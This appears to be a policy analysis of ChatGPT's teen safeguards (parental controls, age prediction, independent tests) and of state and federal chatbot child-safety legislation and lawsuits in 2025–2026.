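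Two other controls were easy to get around. A teenager could escape Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on their device, and could leave Study Hours by deleting a tag from a message. OpenAI told Fried that the Study Hours workaround was intentional, because it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a reasonable choice if parents understand it. The gap in Quiet Hours is harder to defend, because that feature is meant to make ChatGPT unavailable.

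Golin's alternative would depend less on parents. He told Engadget that products should start on their most protective settings, with a time limit that parents could change. OpenAI sets no time limit by default.

### Age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. Adults mistakenly classified as under 18 can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI still did not publish the system's error rates.

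OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarised in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder compared this with a figure of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate applied to all of them, 12 million would get the adult version. This is a rough estimate, because some minors give their real age and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The company postponed the planned adult mode, which would have allowed erotic content.

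TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had also applied teenagers' restrictions to some adults, who worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. OpenAI had said it would accept this kind of error to protect minors, but the system still mistook some teenagers for adults.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

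OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, so the institute may have ended its test too early. Using several signals makes sense because a single statement can mislead, as when an adult is joking or pasting in a child's homework. The test also involved only a few accounts, and testers may not use ChatGPT at the same times or in the same ways as real 13-year-olds, so it cannot show how often the system fails.

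Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in January to "default to a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age. If the user of an account registered to an adult repeatedly claims to be 13, their age is surely in doubt. OpenAI says it adds some protections while it decides, but admits that they are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. A child could spend two weeks with less protection, even if the system eventually got their age right.

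### Common Sense Media's change of position

These results led Common Sense Media to a much harsher recommendation than it had made a year earlier. In September 2025 Torney had called the parental controls a good starting point. That October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers but also saw "meaningful progress" and considered the chatbot valuable for learning. It advised teenagers not to use ChatGPT for emotional support, and in November it rated that use an "Unacceptable Risk". A year later it applied that rating to the whole product and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safety features worked.

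The new rating does not prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute combined two earlier assessments and added tests of severe harms, and it warned against using the results to measure change since 2025. But its recommendation moved close to Golin's position. Golin had asked for proof before OpenAI offered the product to minors. Common Sense Media first welcomed the safeguards, then turned against them after testing. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told Fried that the August launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering to support it.

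Common Sense Media had worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure, and ABC News reported that it receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses its industry funding and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI's money would be more likely to make a verdict on ChatGPT milder than harsher, though funding from competitors could have the opposite effect.

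### Effects on actual teenagers

The institute's testers posed as fictional teenagers, so they could show that an alert failed to arrive but not how often this happens to real families or whether anyone is harmed as a result. OpenAI based its estimates on real conversations but graded only ChatGPT's replies. The estimates do not cover what happened to the people who received those replies, so a rise in compliant replies does not show that self-harm fell.

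An alert that works as intended could also make a teenager's situation worse. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and alerting him to her suicidal thoughts might have put her in more danger. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the alerts about eating disorders because involving the family is among the most effective treatments for adolescents. But she told Engadget that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem.

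Golin said OpenAI should have tried the alerts with a smaller group first, and checked whether they were accurate and whether they led to "better outcomes overall for the teen". Such a trial would come closer to the proof he had asked for in 2025 than any test of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI did not report a trial when it announced the eating disorder alerts.

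## Company promises or binding law

No law obliged OpenAI to run such a trial. Most of the safeguards it introduced for teenagers in 2025 and 2026 were voluntary, so it can weaken or withdraw them when it chooses. Golin thinks families should not have to rely on voluntary safeguards. He argues that companies announce them under pressure, often fail to deliver them, and use them to hold off regulation.

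Golin wanted binding law even when he welcomed a company's promise. In October 2025 Character.AI, the chatbot service that Megan Garcia had sued, pledged to stop minors from using its chatbots. In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), Golin called the pledge "promising" and credited Garcia and other parents, but he wanted lawmakers to make it "a legal standard for all AI companies". One company's pledge doesn't bind its competitors, so a teenager shut out of Character.AI could open another chatbot.

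When OpenAI published its child safety blueprint in April 2026, Golin said the plan ignored harms such as attachment disorder and violence against others. He told the company to "get out of the way" of state bills like the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, which Fairplay had helped to write. A month later OpenAI endorsed KOSA, the federal bill on online platforms' duties toward minors. Golin said in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI's Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) that the endorsement showed the bill's momentum but did nothing about the dangers of OpenAI's own products.

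This position is consistent, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to earn credit. Weeks after Golin told the company to stop obstructing legislation, it backed KOSA, a bill Fairplay campaigned for. He was right that an endorsement doesn't make a product safer. KOSA may also burden OpenAI less than Meta, since Fairplay itself says the bill's main duty applies to social media companies.

### The Instagram study

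The best evidence that companies fail to keep such promises is Meta's record on Instagram. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move all teenagers on Instagram to Teen Accounts, with stricter settings for privacy, messages and sensitive content. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested these protections and Instagram's older safety tools.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, ran the first tests in March 2025. In June and July he worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The testers created accounts posing as teenagers, parents supervising them, and people trying to contact them. They left the teen accounts on their default settings and tested them immediately and again after two weeks. They tested 47 of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website.

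The report rated 30 of the 47 tools (64%) as ineffective or no longer available. Another nine (19%) reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight (17%) worked as advertised. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*.

Meta's list consisted of announcements, some of them for tools it had since dropped. The 64% figure therefore overstates the share of tools still available in 2025 that were failing, but the dropped tools support Golin's point that safeguards can quietly disappear. In Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025), he said more than 80% of the tools did not work as advertised, a figure that includes the nine that did reduce harm. He also concluded that Meta's goal was "to forestall regulation",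 but neglect or poor engineering could produce the same results.

Fairplay was an interested party, since it produced the report with two other campaign groups and used it to call for KOSA. However, Béjar and the academics did the testing, and Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation. Golin told the Associated Press that companies time announcements to hearings. The report adds an example he did not give there, Meta's unveiling of Teen Accounts just before Congress considered KOSA.

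Meta's record is only indirect evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI did release the main safeguards it had promised, but there have been problems with how well they work.

### OpenAI's change of course in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep potentially harmful companion chatbots from minors. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Less than 24 hours later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer personalities that could "act like a friend" and, from December, erotica for verified adults. He acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that AI companies "will never regulate themselves", according to her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against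 Child Safety Legislation*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) also treated the announcement as evidence that self-regulation is insufficient.

The charge of a reversal is only partly fair. In September Altman had already said that adults should be free to have flirtatious conversations, and he offered the erotica only to adults. But he was loosening restrictions within weeks of stressing safety, and before OpenAI had launched age prediction. OpenAI later postponed the adult mode, but that was also its own decision, which it could reverse.

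OpenAI's changing default for training on teenagers' chats affects teenagers more directly. If a law had set the default, OpenAI could not have chosen it for families.

There is less evidence that OpenAI's promises delayed regulation. OpenAI opposed AB 1064 while announcing its own protections, but Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing the bill. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, reports that he feared AB 1064 could amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

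### What the bills would require

Several of these bills cover companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to the committee's analysis, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can count as companion chatbots.

| Bill | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Refer suicidal users to crisis services; remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | In force |
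| AB 1064 (California) | Keep companion chatbots from minors if they could foreseeably cause specified harms | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| SB 1119 (California) | Assess risks, apply protective defaults, alert parents, undergo audits | Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Keep chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 | Senate committee scheduled a markup for 30 April 2026; no later passage known |
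| KOSA (federal) | Take care that platform design does not contribute to serious harm to minors | Senate committee approved it on 5 August 2026; no final passage known |
| People-First bill (model for states and Congress) | Switch off features that put minors at unreasonable risk; do not train on their chats | Lawmakers introduced it in seven states and the US House; no enactment known |

A law can leave much of the problem unsolved. SB 243 was already in force in California when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT there and found that it sometimes failed to offer a crisis resource when one was needed. These failures do not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol but sets no success rate.

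SB 1119 is much more demanding. The version the committee analysed would require companies to delete a minor's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. It would also limit a minor to one hour per conversation and two hours a day unless a parent changed the settings. These defaults address Golin's complaints about memory and time limits. Companies would have 12 hours to alert a linked parent to a substantial risk of harm. OpenAI's own target is one hour, but that target carries no penalty if the company misses it.

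Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the final law includes time limits and alerts to parents. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it.

The bills also differ in who can take a company to court. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The June version of SB 1119 let public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. It also let minors who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue for damages. The GUARD Act would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots expose minors to sexual content.

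*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would set the strictest standard of liability. It would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. A family in the Raines' position would not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, but would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which OpenAI denies. Users could also claim $5,000 for each breach of the bill's privacy rules, and attorneys general could enforce the whole law.

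Even so, the bill requires less than Golin asked for in September 2025. Companies would have to publish risk assessments at least every quarter and pay if their products hurt someone, but the bill doesn't ban chatbots for minors or make companies prove them safe before release. The risk of having to pay gives companies a reason to test, but a child may already have been harmed by the time a court applies the rule. AB 1064 came closer to Golin's original demand because it would have let companies offer minors a companion chatbot only if the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of harming them, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* explains.

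Congress is divided over KOSA mainly because of its duty of care, which would legally require platforms to be designed so that they do not contribute to serious harm to minors. The House left the duty out of the package it passed 267 to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called that package "toothless". The Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

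Some parents who say chatbots harmed their children agree with Golin that families should not bear most of the responsibility for protecting them. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported that the Raines and Garcia supported the GUARD Act and warned against proposals that leave most of the work to families. A rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, which OpenAI supported, would have companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots. The parents did not name that bill in their warning.

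In July 2026 two Democrats introduced a federal version of the People-First bill in the House. Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) says the bill would let individuals sue and leave stronger state laws in place.

### The California ballot measure

Much can depend on the wording of a law that a company supports, as two rival ballot measures in California showed. A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed a measure that reused much of the bill's text. In December 2025, OpenAI responded with one that largely restated SB 243. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI's measure was a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections.

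The two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to use age assurance, provide parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It would also bar them from aiming advertising at children or letting chatbots simulate romantic relationships with children. The state attorney general would enforce the rules.

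In the merger, Common Sense Media gave up some of its original terms, including a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk and, according to MEXC, a right for parents and children to sue over harm.

Other child safety groups objected. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported on a letter from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, which said the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The groups said it covered only "severe harms", a definition that left out mental or emotional distress caused by chatbots. Lawmakers would also have needed a two-thirds vote to change the measure, which could have locked in weak rules as the technology changed. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure in another letter.

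One of the signatories was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which wrote the People-First bill with Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America. Fairplay does not appear to have taken a public position on the measure.

Common Sense Media still called the merged ballot measure the strongest law of its kind, but both it and OpenAI had said they might drop the measure if legislators acted. In March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) welcomed new bills from three lawmakers. The two backers put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119. The June version of that bill restored families' right to sue, which the merged measure had dropped.

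The episode complicates Golin's account because OpenAI fought one bill and then proposed a weak measure before eventually supporting a law that could expose it to lawsuits. But a company that supports regulation can also try to shape it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

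### Objections to legislation

Some critics think lawmakers are repeating mistakes they made with social media. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans do little to protect children and can cut them off from useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warned that companies would find a patchwork of state laws hard to follow. Ambrose prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

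This objection is stronger against the GUARD Act than against the People-First bill, which does not ban anyone. Parental controls alone would not address Golin's concerns, though, because he says most parents never use them.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned that age checks using identity documents and biometric data give companies sensitive information, which smaller firms might be tempted to use for advertising. It still favoured legislation, with external audits of systems such as OpenAI's age prediction.

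California has chosen a less intrusive method of checking age. From 2027, parents will be able to set a child's phone or computer to send apps an age bracket without identifying the child, and SB 1119 relies on this signal. This avoids collecting documents but depends on parents setting up the device. The People-First bill reduces the need for age checks by applying many of its privacy rules to adults as well.

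Free speech is a harder question because American courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In Garcia's case, a judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defence and let the suit proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. The committee's staff concluded that states can restrict an AI system operating on its own, but acknowledged that restrictions on AI might violate the rights of people who use it to express themselves. EPIC (2026) supports regulation but warned Maryland's legislators that a poorly drafted chatbot bill could be ineffective and vulnerable in court.

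Industry groups objected to the detail and cost of SB 1119. The American Innovators Network said the bill would disproportionately burden startups, which have fewer resources than OpenAI to spend on audits and compliance.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI released parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. The June version of SB 1119 gave companies until July 2027 to meet its main duties and the attorney general until January 2028 to write rules for audits. The audits would begin 180 days later. On that timetable, the first mandatory audits could come almost three years after Golin called for regulation.

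This is a good reason to welcome voluntary safeguards in the meantime, but not a reason to go without a law. A statute can also leave technical details to a regulator who can update them. The People-First bill, for example, lets the attorney general set the tests for risk and decide which design features are too dangerous for minors.

### The attorneys general

States can act against chatbot companies under existing laws, including bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. EPIC has compiled a guide to these laws. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, asking for safety tests before release and independent audits.

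Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, four months before the eight other states did, as Bernard and Hendrix reported. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These suits show that a company's promises can have legal force even when no statute required them. If a company advertises a protection that does not work, a state may be able to sue it for deceiving the public. A state would have a weaker deception case against a company that promised teenagers very little, but SB 1119 will require protections whether or not a company has promised them.
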